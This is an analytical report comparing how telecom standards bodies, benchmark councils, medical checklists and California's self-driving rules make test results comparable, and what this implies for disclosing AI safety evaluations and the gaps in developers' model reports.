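| Dense urban | Fast mobile internet | Download speed of 100 Mbit/s as users experience it |
| Rural | Fast mobile internet | A data link that still works at 500 km/h |
| Urban, many devices | Sensors and similar equipment | 1 million devices per square kilometre |
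| Urban, high reliability | Control systems that can't tolerate delay | 99.999% of short messages delivered within a millisecond at the edge of coverage |

The assessment has five main steps:

1. The proposer describes the technology on a template, which asks for details as fine as the antenna tilt in the proposer's own tests.
2. The proposer evaluates the candidate by the same guidelines that outsiders will use, or endorses someone else's evaluation. ITU treats a submission without one as incomplete.
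3. Independent evaluation groups that have registered with ITU do their own assessments.
4. ITU's working party reviews all the results and decides whether the candidate meets the requirements.
5. ITU adds successful candidates to its 5G specifications.

The template asks for so much engineering detail because a candidate is a design whose performance outsiders have to calculate or simulate. They need to know how the design works, but not how its designers arrived at it. With a language model, outsiders have to test the model itself.

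ITU cautions that its requirements do not describe how a technology will perform in real networks under other conditions. A pass shows that a design can reach the required figures in five simulated settings.

### Two candidates that the groups could not confirm

Ten groups confirmed 3GPP's main 5G candidate. Two other candidates, DECT-2020 and EUHT, caused more difficulty, as ITU's *Agreed ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2020) records. DECT-2020 came from the European standards body ETSI and an industry association, the DECT Forum, and EUHT came from the company Nufront. DECT-2020 can form a mesh, in which devices communicate directly with each other.

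ETSI and the DECT Forum had submitted DECT-2020 as part of a set with 3GPP's technology. Each member of a set has to pass in at least two environments, and they had proposed DECT-2020 for only the two urban ones in the last rows of the table, so it had to pass in both. Three groups found that it failed in the high-reliability environment. A fourth thought it passed there but could not decide about the environment with many devices. Only the proposers, in their own evaluation, found that it passed in both. Of the eight groups that assessed EUHT, six found that it failed in at least one environment, one was undecided and one found that it passed everything.

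ITU made a one-time exception and reopened the independent evaluation rather than telling both proposers to start again, which might have taken until 2023 or 2024. The groups could revise their earlier reports and use detailed specifications and other material that had arrived too late for the first round. ITU froze both specifications at their July 2020 versions, so a verdict could change only because of better information or a different analysis, not because a proposer had improved its technology during the re-evaluation.

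ITU's *The outcome of ‘Way Forward’ Option 2* (2021) gives the new verdicts on DECT-2020. Three of six groups found that it passed in both environments. Two found that it passed with many devices but could not reach a conclusion on high reliability, and the sixth reached no conclusion on either. No group now thought that it failed, and ITU accepted the technology. The working party's chairman had earlier summarised ITU's duty as having "no doubt" that a technology meets the requirements, which is hard to reconcile with accepting one while three groups were undecided.

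ITU does not say what information changed the groups' minds. One clue is that, according to ITU, the Canadian group had to go beyond the standard guidelines, mainly to simulate the mesh. A fixed test may not cover an unfamiliar design, and evaluators who each improvise a method can reach different verdicts. The groups also varied in their independence. One of the six belonged to ETSI, according to ITU's list of documents, although to a different committee from the one that proposed DECT-2020.

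EUHT did not qualify, and Nufront submitted a revised version in 2022. ITU asked for a record of the changes from the earlier specification, which would also help readers of a report on a new version of an AI model. ITU's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2022) shows how four groups judged the revision:

| Test environment | 5G India Forum | 5GMF (Japan) | BNRist (Beijing) | Wireless World Research Forum |
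|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor hotspot | Fail | Fail | Pass | No verdict |
| Dense urban | Fail | Fail | Pass | No verdict |
| Rural | Fail | No verdict | Pass | No verdict |
| Urban, many devices | Fail | No verdict | Pass | Fail |
| Urban, high reliability | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The Indian and Beijing groups disagreed on all five environments, although both used ITU's guidelines. Evaluators who follow the same method can therefore still reach different results when each runs its own simulations. ITU weighed the reports together and rejected the candidate. Nufront tried again in 2024, and three groups found unmet requirements in every environment they judged, according to ITU's *The outcome for the “Nufront Proponent”* (2025). For that round, ITU allowed the groups to concentrate on requirements that the earlier version had failed. This saves work but could miss changes that made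 the candidate worse on other requirements.

ITU is preparing equivalent documents for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030. IAFI, an Indian telecommunications association, proposed text for the evaluation guidelines ahead of a meeting in February 2025. The proposed text keeps 5G's named test environments, with an editor's note that the choice of "more stringent" radio conditions needs more discussion. A timeline from Nokia (2024) puts the finished specifications around 2030. If that plan has held, ITU is still settling the rules in 2026 and has no 6G candidates to evaluate.

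### What a phone with a learned component has to prove

A conformance test checks whether a finished product, such as a phone, reaches the required performance. A laboratory sets the test conditions and connects the phone to equipment that imitates the network. 3GPP's working group RAN4 sets the performance requirements. 3GPP's study of machine learning defines "testing" as a developer's check on unseen data at the end of training, and notes that this definition does not apply to conformance tests.

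RAN4 first considered two goals for these tests. One was to check that a phone runs a specific model properly, possibly one given in the specification. The other was to check that a learned feature brings a minimum gain in fixed conditions. 3GPP's *Topic summary* (2024), a record of companies' proposals for a meeting that October, shows that they had since agreed on the broader goal of verifying that the feature reaches a minimum performance. This leaves the choice of model to the manufacturer. The August 2025 draft of RAN4's contribution puts this goal first but still lists the older two as options for particular tests. It also rules out studying requirements for training unless 3GPP defines a training procedure, so a manufacturer can train on any data without disclosing it.

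The pass mark depends partly on what people want from the feature. Companies agreed that the requirement for predicting how a radio channel will change should be no worse than the requirement for the older method, where a comparable one exists. They could not agree on a requirement for predicting the best radio beam. Qualcomm argued that a less accurate prediction could still be worthwhile because it reduces signalling. The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO replied that a network acting on worse predictions might perform worse overall.

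### Conditions a phone does not declare

A phone tells the network which features and settings it supports. RAN4 wants learned features to reach a minimum level in identified conditions without getting significantly worse in others. In October 2024 companies made quite different proposals for testing this:

| Company or institute | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Apple | Set minimum performance for the conditions linked to what a phone declares, and treat undeclared ones as the "other" conditions |
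| CAICT, a Chinese research institute | Consider requiring at least the older method's performance in conditions the phone does not report as applicable |
| ZTE | Define a significant loss by adding a margin to the known gain from the learned method |
| CATT | Postpone generalisation tests until RAN4 has worked out the basic ones |
| NTT DOCOMO | Have no separate generalisation test for fixed conditions, since older tests never had one and a pass never excused poor performance elsewhere |

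A phone's declaration works like a generalisation claim that a laboratory can check. If laboratories tested only the declared conditions, a manufacturer could avoid difficult tests by declaring very little. CAICT's proposal would discourage this by setting a minimum for undeclared conditions too. A phone could meet that minimum by switching off its learned model and using the older method, which is reasonable as long as the phone detects when to switch.

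By August 2025 RAN4 had chosen a baseline method. Under this method, RAN4 may define several tests that keep the phone's settings the same and vary the surroundings from one test to the next, such as the antenna layout, the carrier frequency or the phone's speed. Conditions stay fixed within each test. The draft does not define how large a loss counts as significant, and leaves the exact tests to be decided case by case. For compressing channel measurements, it defers the minimum performance levels to Release 20.

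### Training for the known test

Manufacturers can read a published conformance test before they train their models. A manufacturer that trained mainly on the listed conditions could pass the test and still sell a phone that works badly in other conditions. RAN4's draft states that tests should prevent this. *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems*, by three Nokia engineers, warns that testing with oversimplified or known models might not reflect performance in real networks.

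The Korea Testing Laboratory proposed that RAN4 first check whether its test settings can prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training conditions too closely to work well in others. If the settings might not be enough, the laboratory proposed checking the phone itself for overfitting. Apple suggested a single test on a random mixture of configurations. A model trained on all of them would pass if its performance was close enough to that of models trained for each one.

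A calculation shows how much unpredictability could help. Suppose a phone's model works in 80% of a very large set of possible conditions. If the standard publishes ten test conditions and the manufacturer trains for them, the phone passes. If the laboratory draws ten conditions at random after training, the chance that the model works in all of them is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11%. The disadvantage is that two phones tested on different draws no longer face the same test. Testers could avoid this by using one secret draw for every phone, but they would have to replace it once manufacturers learned what it contained.

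RAN4's draft allows test data from real networks but uses simulated channels as the baseline. It relies more on varying the published conditions and on monitoring phones in use. The draft also favours monitoring as a way to deal with manufacturers replacing the model after the phone has passed. Samsung and Apple objected that formally retesting every update would be a huge burden. The operator China Mobile pointed out that monitoring serves a different purpose from checking a new model before anyone loads it. Ericsson proposed recording the inputs from the original test and replaying them to the new model. Comparing the two versions this way would take little effort, but a manufacturer that had kept the inputs could train on them.

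### Private training data and a shared test

Compression is harder to test because a decoder must reconstruct the measurement that the phone's neural network compresses. RAN4 considered four sources for the test decoder: the phone's manufacturer, a maker of network equipment, the 3GPP specification, or the maker of the test equipment, working from the specification. A phone manufacturer can fit its network exactly to the decoder if it supplies the decoder or if the specification defines the decoder in full.

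RAN4's companies ran an experiment to see whether their networks would work consistently with a common decoder. They combined data from MediaTek, Ericsson, Vivo, Oppo and Nokia, trained a decoder on the mixture and froze it. Each company then trained its own phone-side network to work with that decoder. 3GPP gives the spread of the companies' similarity scores around their average:

| Training data for the phone's network | Test data | Spread of scores |
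|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Mixed | −2% to +1.4% |
| The company's own | Mixed | About ±4% |
| The company's own | The company's own | −40% to +13% |

Only the test data changes between the last two rows. Companies that trained on their own data but took the same test scored within about 4% of the average. The scores spread much further when each company used its own test data, even though all the companies had generated their data from the same written assumptions. Without outlying results, the spread in the last row shrinks to between 5% and 8% either way, so a few datasets caused much of the difference. The shared test was also partly familiar to the five companies whose data went into it.

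This result is good evidence that a common test can make products comparable even if their training is not disclosed, and that matching descriptions of test conditions may not be enough. RAN4 concluded that test equipment makers could build the decoder themselves if the specification fixes its structure and they all use the same dataset.

A common decoder can also favour some designs. Samsung had trained the frozen decoder alongside a more complex network, and many companies found that the simplest type of phone-side network did worse with it than other types did. Most found that training the decoder with several types of network improved the simplest type's results.

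Fixed tests would have the same strengths and weaknesses for AI models. Suppose a standard tested the models of Developers A and B from the earlier example on the scenario families that A used in training, and allowed harmful behaviour in at most 2% of runs. A would pass with 1% and B would fail with 4%. The comparison would be fair for those families, and neither company would have to disclose anything about its training. However, customers would not learn about A's 12% failure rate on other families.

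The standard could follow CAICT's proposal and add a looser limit, such as 5%, for families that a developer has not declared. A would then fail the looser limit and B would still fail the stricter one, so both would have to improve. The testers would have to keep the undeclared families private, or A could pass by training on those too.

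## Disclosure rules in computing benchmarks, medicine and self-driving cars

A conformance test needs an agreed pass mark. A field without one can still require disclosure, which may let readers compare results. Computer makers, medical researchers and self-driving car companies have worked under disclosure rules, with very different degrees of success.

### Database benchmarks and their auditors

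The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is an association of computer companies, founded in 1988, that sets speed tests for database systems. In its best-known test, TPC-C, a simulated wholesale company handles its customers' orders, and the score is a number of transactions per minute. Companies choose their own machines and software and have a strong commercial interest in a high score, so TPC regulates how they document it. TPC (2015) sets out the procedure in its policies, and has since issued newer editions such as *Policies v6.20*:

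1. The company behind the test has the result certified. Depending on the benchmark, either a certified auditor or a review board checks that it complies with the "spirit and letter" of the rules.
2. The company alerts all TPC members before it announces the result to the public.
3. On the day of the alert, it files a summary, a full disclosure report and supporting files. Together they have to be detailed enough for another member to recreate the result.
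4. Other members can challenge the result. A technical board examines the challenge and makes a recommendation, on which the council votes.
5. If the council finds that the result broke the rules, TPC marks it as withdrawn, and nobody may use it in new publicity.

Auditors have to pass an exam and an interview and serve an apprenticeship. The policies also define terms that companies could use misleadingly in marketing. For example, a company has to count processors the same way in its test report and its advertising. Companies may reuse the test code and tuning methods from a rival's full disclosure report in their own TPC tests. This stops a company from winning by keeping a technique secret, but it also helps every company tune its system to the benchmark.

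A dispute in 2000 shows how the process works. In February, Bill Gates launched Windows 2000 with a record TPC-C score of 227,079 transactions per minute, which Microsoft's database had reached on a cluster of 12 Compaq servers. Someone within TPC then challenged how the system handled primary keys, the fields that uniquely identify records, such as employee numbers. Microsoft had split the database across the servers, and the software could not update primary keys in a database split that way. Computerworld's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* (2000) reported in early July that TPC had found the result "noncompliant" and removed it from the official records.

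Microsoft called the ruling a technicality and reran the tests within weeks. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (2000), the same 12 servers reached 229,913 transactions per minute, about 1% more than before, so leaving out the function had probably not inflated the original score by much. But the original system didn't do everything the benchmark required of its competitors, and its score would have misled a buyer who needed the missing function.

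The February result had apparently passed an audit, so the auditor alone was not enough to catch the problem. Some press reports named Oracle, Microsoft's main rival, as the challenger. The ruling applied to all vendors. IBM had to add the missing function to its database before it could submit a new result, and within a month another ten results came off the list, all from Oracle and Sybase databases and some dating back to 1996. But the process was slow, and Microsoft had been advertising its record for five months by the time TPC removed it.

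By then IBM had set a new record of 440,879, using 32 servers. Microsoft's best new result was 262,243, using 12. IBM's system was much faster overall, but Microsoft's handled about 21,900 transactions per server, compared with IBM's 13,800. The servers also differed in size, so neither the total nor the per-server figure is enough to judge which system was the better purchase. TPC therefore also publishes each system's price relative to its performance.

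TPC has less control over companies that don't submit their results. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that Nvidia claimed to have beaten one record by a factor of 37. TPC accused it of altering the benchmark and not filing official results. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing and said it was working with TPC to submit official results. TPC can also act against its members' advertising. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 and publicly reprimanded it for an unsupported claim in a newspaper advertisement, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). The fine was trivial for such a large company, so the reprimand was probably the greater penalty.

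Even a fully audited score may not predict performance under other conditions. A full disclosure report for a database called Goldilocks (TPC, 2026) warns that results may vary significantly in other operating environments. It advises customers not to substitute TPC-C for a test of their own application when making important purchasing decisions. Safety reports could include a similar warning next to their headline figures, preferably naming the situations the tests left out.

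### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computers train and run AI models. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs them, sorts the results into two divisions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the closed division must use the same model as the reference version, while those in the open division can retrain it or use a different one. AIwire (2025) reports that each benchmark's specification fixes the exact version of the model, the input data, how entrants prepare it, and the accuracy they must reach.

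Two results in the closed division of the same benchmark therefore differ because of the hardware or the software that runs the model. In the open division, a faster result could also come from a smaller or simpler model. A reader would need to know which model the company used, how the company retrained it and how accurate it was, and even then could not tell how much of the speed came from the chip.

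The closed division excludes some useful techniques, such as sparsity, which saves time by skipping calculations that would contribute nothing to the answer. Sparsity usually requires some adjustment in training, which slightly changes the model. In the closed division, "Everybody has to do the same math," an Nvidia manager explained in HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022). A customer who plans to use sparsity will learn more from an open-division result.

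AMD entered a new chip in MLPerf's open division but wrote that it had followed the closed division's rules, so readers could compare the result with closed ones. The claim may be true, but entering the open division does not establish it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to identify any difference in division, benchmark version or verification status wherever they compare results, and forbid comparisons with results from outside MLPerf. A review committee oversees submissions, and MLCommons requires source code so that others can replicate the results.

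ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses are a similar pair for tests of AI models. Safety testers could likewise report one set of results under fixed prompts, tools and scoring, and another under conditions that each developer chooses and describes. But MLPerf's closed division gives everyone the same model, while safety tests compare different models, so developers would still have to disclose their training conditions.

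### What medical checklists ask for

Medical researchers often build models that predict a patient's risk, for example of dying after an operation. TRIPOD, a checklist published in 2015, lists what researchers should report when they publish such a model. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item version that also covers machine learning, replaced it in 2024.

Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report the sources of the training data and the test data separately, along with the collection dates. They should also identify any differences between the two in the type of hospital or clinic, the rules for including patients, the outcome the model predicts and the information it uses. When they test a model on new data, they should also compare the patients' characteristics with those in the training data. For example, if a team trained a model in a university hospital and tested it on older patients in rural clinics,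 it would have to report the age difference.

The laws and guidelines for AI developers have no such item. A version for safety reports would need to refer to scenario families, tools and conversation length instead of hospitals and patients. Medical researchers also have an easier task, because they can summarise most of their data in a table of ages, diagnoses and test results.

CONSORT-AI (2020) covers clinical trials in which some patients receive care involving an AI system. Its checklist includes the system's version, how staff obtained and selected the input data, how they handled poor-quality inputs, how people worked with the system, and what errors the system made. It covers training in much less detail than TRIPOD+AI does, because a trial tests a finished system. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, and includes items on how researchers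 handled their data and on possible bias.

These checklists are difficult to follow partly because machine learning and medicine use some terms differently. In machine learning, "validation data" usually means data that developers use to choose settings during training, while in medicine, "validation" usually means testing a finished model on other patients. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a tuning score for the result of an independent test. *Machine Learning Models to Forecast Outcomes of Pituitary Surgery* names differences in terminology as one barrier to using the original TRIPOD for machine learning, and adjusts two of its terms for this reason.

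### How often researchers follow the checklists

*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* examined 152 articles from 2018 and 2019 across all medical fields. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* examined 62 publications on cancer from 2019. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* examined 53 studies of COVID-19 and used different checklists for conventional statistics and machine learning.

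| Sample | Checklist | Share of items reported |
|---|---|---|
| 152 machine-learning articles, all fields | TRIPOD | Median 38.7% |
| 62 machine-learning publications, cancer | TRIPOD | Median 41%, range 10% to 67% |
| 31 COVID-19 studies, conventional statistics | TRIPOD | Mean 38.1% |
| 22 COVID-19 studies, machine learning | TRIPOD+AI | Mean 28.4% |

Most studies left out more than half of the checklist items. Of the 62 cancer publications, only 12 reported at least half. In the largest sample, only 5.2% of articles adequately specified their model, and only 3.9% showed the flow of participants through the study. Without an adequate specification, other researchers can't use the model or test it on their own patients.

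These percentages give every item the same weight, so a poorly worded title counts as much as a missing model. A study could report 80% of the items and still omit the one that matters most for comparing its model with another. The number of studies that described the differences between their training and test data would be more useful.

The machine-learning COVID-19 studies were scored on TRIPOD+AI, which is newer and longer than the original TRIPOD checklist used for the conventional studies, so their lower figure may reflect the checklist more than worse reporting. On the original TRIPOD, the machine-learning studies in the two older reviews reported about as much as the conventional COVID-19 studies. Many of the COVID-19 studies also probably appeared before TRIPOD+AI existed, so their authors could not have followed it.

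None of these reviews shows whether TRIPOD+AI improved reporting. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes plans for two reviews, covering the same periods and fields as the two older reviews, to find out how complete reporting was before the new checklist and which machine-learning issues the old checklist missed. Later studies can use them as a baseline.

There is better evidence on journals' endorsement of the original CONSORT, the general checklist for clinical trials. In a Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't on 27 measures of complete reporting. Endorsing journals did better on 25, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

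Endorsement therefore probably helped a little, but very few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals. Journals with more careful editors may be more likely to endorse a checklist. Endorsement can also mean anything from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a completed form that an editor checks. A developer's promise to follow a reporting guideline for AI evaluations could be just as vague unless someone compares its reports with the guideline.

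Even with complete reporting, two medical models can't be compared directly if they were tested on different patients. If one team tests its model on 500 patients in Madrid and another on 2,000 in Toronto, the better score may come from easier cases. The checklists help readers notice that the patients differed, but finding out which model is better requires testing both on the same patients.

### Operational design domains

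Developers of self-driving cars declare the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its *operational design domain*. A domain might cover city streets in Phoenix at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, but not in heavy rain. The international standard ISO 34503, from 2023, provides a shared vocabulary for describing these conditions. It divides them into scenery, such as road types and junctions; the environment, such as weather and lighting; and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the vehicle's speed.

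California uses these domains in its permits for testing driverless cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains its proposed rules in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). A company has to identify common conditions in which its vehicle can't drive itself reliably, and explain how the vehicle safely stops driving itself if it encounters them. It also has to describe the domain to police and firefighters by area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Any change to the domain needs a substantive review before approval.

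An operational design domain describes intended use, and a company can declare one without revealing what its system was trained on. In a safety report, such a declaration would complement a list of scenario families. A developer could declare that a model is intended for office work with email and calendar tools, then show which parts of that work its training and tests covered. A self-driving car also has to do something safe when it leaves its domain, such as pulling over. Language models usually have no such fallback, and users can ask them about almost anything.

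### Why California's disengagement reports failed

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their *disengagements*, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself because of a failure or a safety concern. The DMV published the reports every year, with the number of miles each company had driven. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives what looks like a simple measure of safety. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* did this for the last set of reports:

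| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that was criticising a proposed liability law backed by Nuro's partner Uber, concluded that Nuro's cars were not ready for passengers. By the same measure, miles per disengagement, Zoox was three times as safe as Waymo. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% interval is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The companies may have counted different things or driven in different conditions.

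The DMV itself warned against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which stated that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things, but it still used the figures to pick out the companies with "real capability".

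One fault was the definition of a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined it as a deactivation after a detected failure, or one that "the safe operation of the vehicle" required. If a test driver took over because a cyclist wobbled, one company might report this as a safety matter, while another might replay the moment in a simulator, decide that the car would have handled it, and leave it out. The DMV later described the same rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the rule's text. A company with cautious drivers could therefore look worse than one whose drivers waited until the last moment.

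The miles were no more comparable than the disengagements. Suppose two companies use identical cars that disengage once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. If a company drives a share $s$ of its miles in the city, its miles per disengagement are

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{1{,}000} + \dfrac{1-s}{20{,}000}}.$$

A company that does 90% of its driving in the city averages about 1,100 miles per disengagement, and one that does 10% there averages about 6,900. The second looks about six times as safe, even though both use the same car. The reports did describe the location and conditions of each disengagement, but to correct for the difference, readers would also need to know how many miles each company drove in each kind of place.

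The reports also left out much of the driving. Companies did not have to include simulations, tests outside California or any driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. As a company expanded its commercial service, most of its driving therefore dropped out of the reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than its test miles.

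Even the test miles in the table may be incomplete. The three companies' figures add up to 4.7 million miles, about half of the total for all companies. The Assembly's paper puts driverless testing at 4.2 million miles, so Consumer Watchdog may have counted only cars with a safety driver. Driverless testing made up 36% of test miles in 2023, according to figures in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and nearly half in the last reports. A disengagement is a different kind of event in a driverless car because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over.

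Waymo drove about 30 times as far per disengagement as Nuro, and differences in counting and routes would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Nuro's own figure also fell, from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder routes or told its drivers to take over sooner. A regulator could ask Nuro which of these happened, but the public could not tell from the two averages.

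### What California changed

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explained that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report more specific events:

| Event | Definition | Which vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and deployment |
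| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue without a human driver or retrieval | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Crash | The federal reporting format | Testing and deployment |

They also have to report their total miles under both kinds of permit, which brings commercial driving into the data.

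The hard-braking rule most clearly improves comparison, because a computer can apply it to a car's records without anyone judging whether the event was important. It does not directly measure safety, since a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing. Companies have to report where the car braked and what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help separate good reactions from false alarms.

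To report system failures, a company still has to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover. Companies and other interested parties had asked for this measure, arguing that the old one led to reports of routine events with no bearing on safety. The narrower definition should remove many such events, but a company could also use it to leave out takeovers that an outsider would want to see. Total miles also won't show how much of the driving was in difficult conditions.

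The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions will take effect in stages, so it is too early to judge whether the new data will support comparisons. The immobilisation reports at least fill a known gap, because until now the DMV had learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper.

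California has also had to deal with doubts about what a company told it. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. The regulator needed access to the whole recording, which a more precise definition would not have given it.

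### When disclosure made results comparable

Disclosure led to useful comparisons when companies measured the same thing, divided it by the same unit and let someone else check the result.

| Scheme | Shared definition | Shared denominator | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Detailed rules for each test | Yes, a minute of the same workload | Auditors and rival companies |
| MLPerf, closed division | Same model, data and accuracy target | Yes, the same benchmark and scenario | Review committee with access to source code |
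| Medical checklists | Shared list of items to report | No, each study has its own patients | Depends on the journal |
| California's old reports | Legal definition that companies applied differently | Miles, but on different roads | Companies reported their own data |

The old disengagement reports show how ranking AI models by their rate of harmful behaviour can mislead. Like "disengagements per thousand miles", "harmful runs per thousand" is less objective than it looks. The count depends on what the grader considers harmful, and a thousand runs of easy scenarios are not equivalent to a thousand hard ones. Making such figures mandatory and public would not fix either problem.

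TPC and MLPerf also have advantages that safety reporting lacks. Speed is easier to define than harm, and companies that expect a poor score can decline to enter, so the published results come mostly from companies that stand to gain from them. Their rivals have a reason to look for mistakes and enough detail to find them. AI developers have the same reason to examine each other's safety claims, but they can't rerun a competitor's private tests.

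## What developers leave out, and the reasons for withholding it

Unlike companies that enter TPC's tests, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much to publish. Researchers who graded their reports found large gaps. Developers give several reasons for these gaps, some much better than others.

### Three reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM. For most tests, two of the researchers separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their ratings to the companies for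 comment.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full for some test. But no company came close to that on any single test:

| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

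Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find faults in laboratory procedures. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the original chart showed that the model had improved without showing that it was already near expert level.

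OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may therefore have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation at the time.

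Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without publishing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. The missing items included an example question, a full account of how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

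The sample is small and now old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are getting more detailed. They chose companies that already published more than most, so a typical report from that spring was probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which might have made them stricter or more lenient than an outsider. Since STREAM has no criterion on training conditions, the study can't show how well the companies described them.

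### Wider surveys

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how each built, tested and distributed its main model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the drop may come from changes in the scoring, since only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But there were also some real reversals. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

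The counts for individual indicators are more useful to a reader of safety reports than the average:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published on release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safety measures work | 3 |
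| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI, Alibaba and Writer had all published overlap figures for earlier models. Either the companies stopped publishing them, or the Index has a stricter standard. Even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 and earned every point for describing how it built its model, got no points for overlap.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found similar results in a larger sample of 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks of responsible AI. It also describes a decline in transparency in 2025, but this probably comes from Wan and colleagues' Index, so it is not separate evidence.

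Like STREAM, all these surveys measure how much a company documents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that their evaluations were good.

### What companies have filed under the new laws

California's AB 2013, a law on training-data transparency, took effect at the start of 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the first responses. OpenAI posted a short document with general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted a similarly brief statement that covers everything from its advertising products to YouTube and Gemini. Readers cannot learn from either document whether the synthetic data included scenarios like those in the company's safety tests.

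SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, has already led to a dispute about a missing assessment. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in its May 2026 framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of at least three violations.

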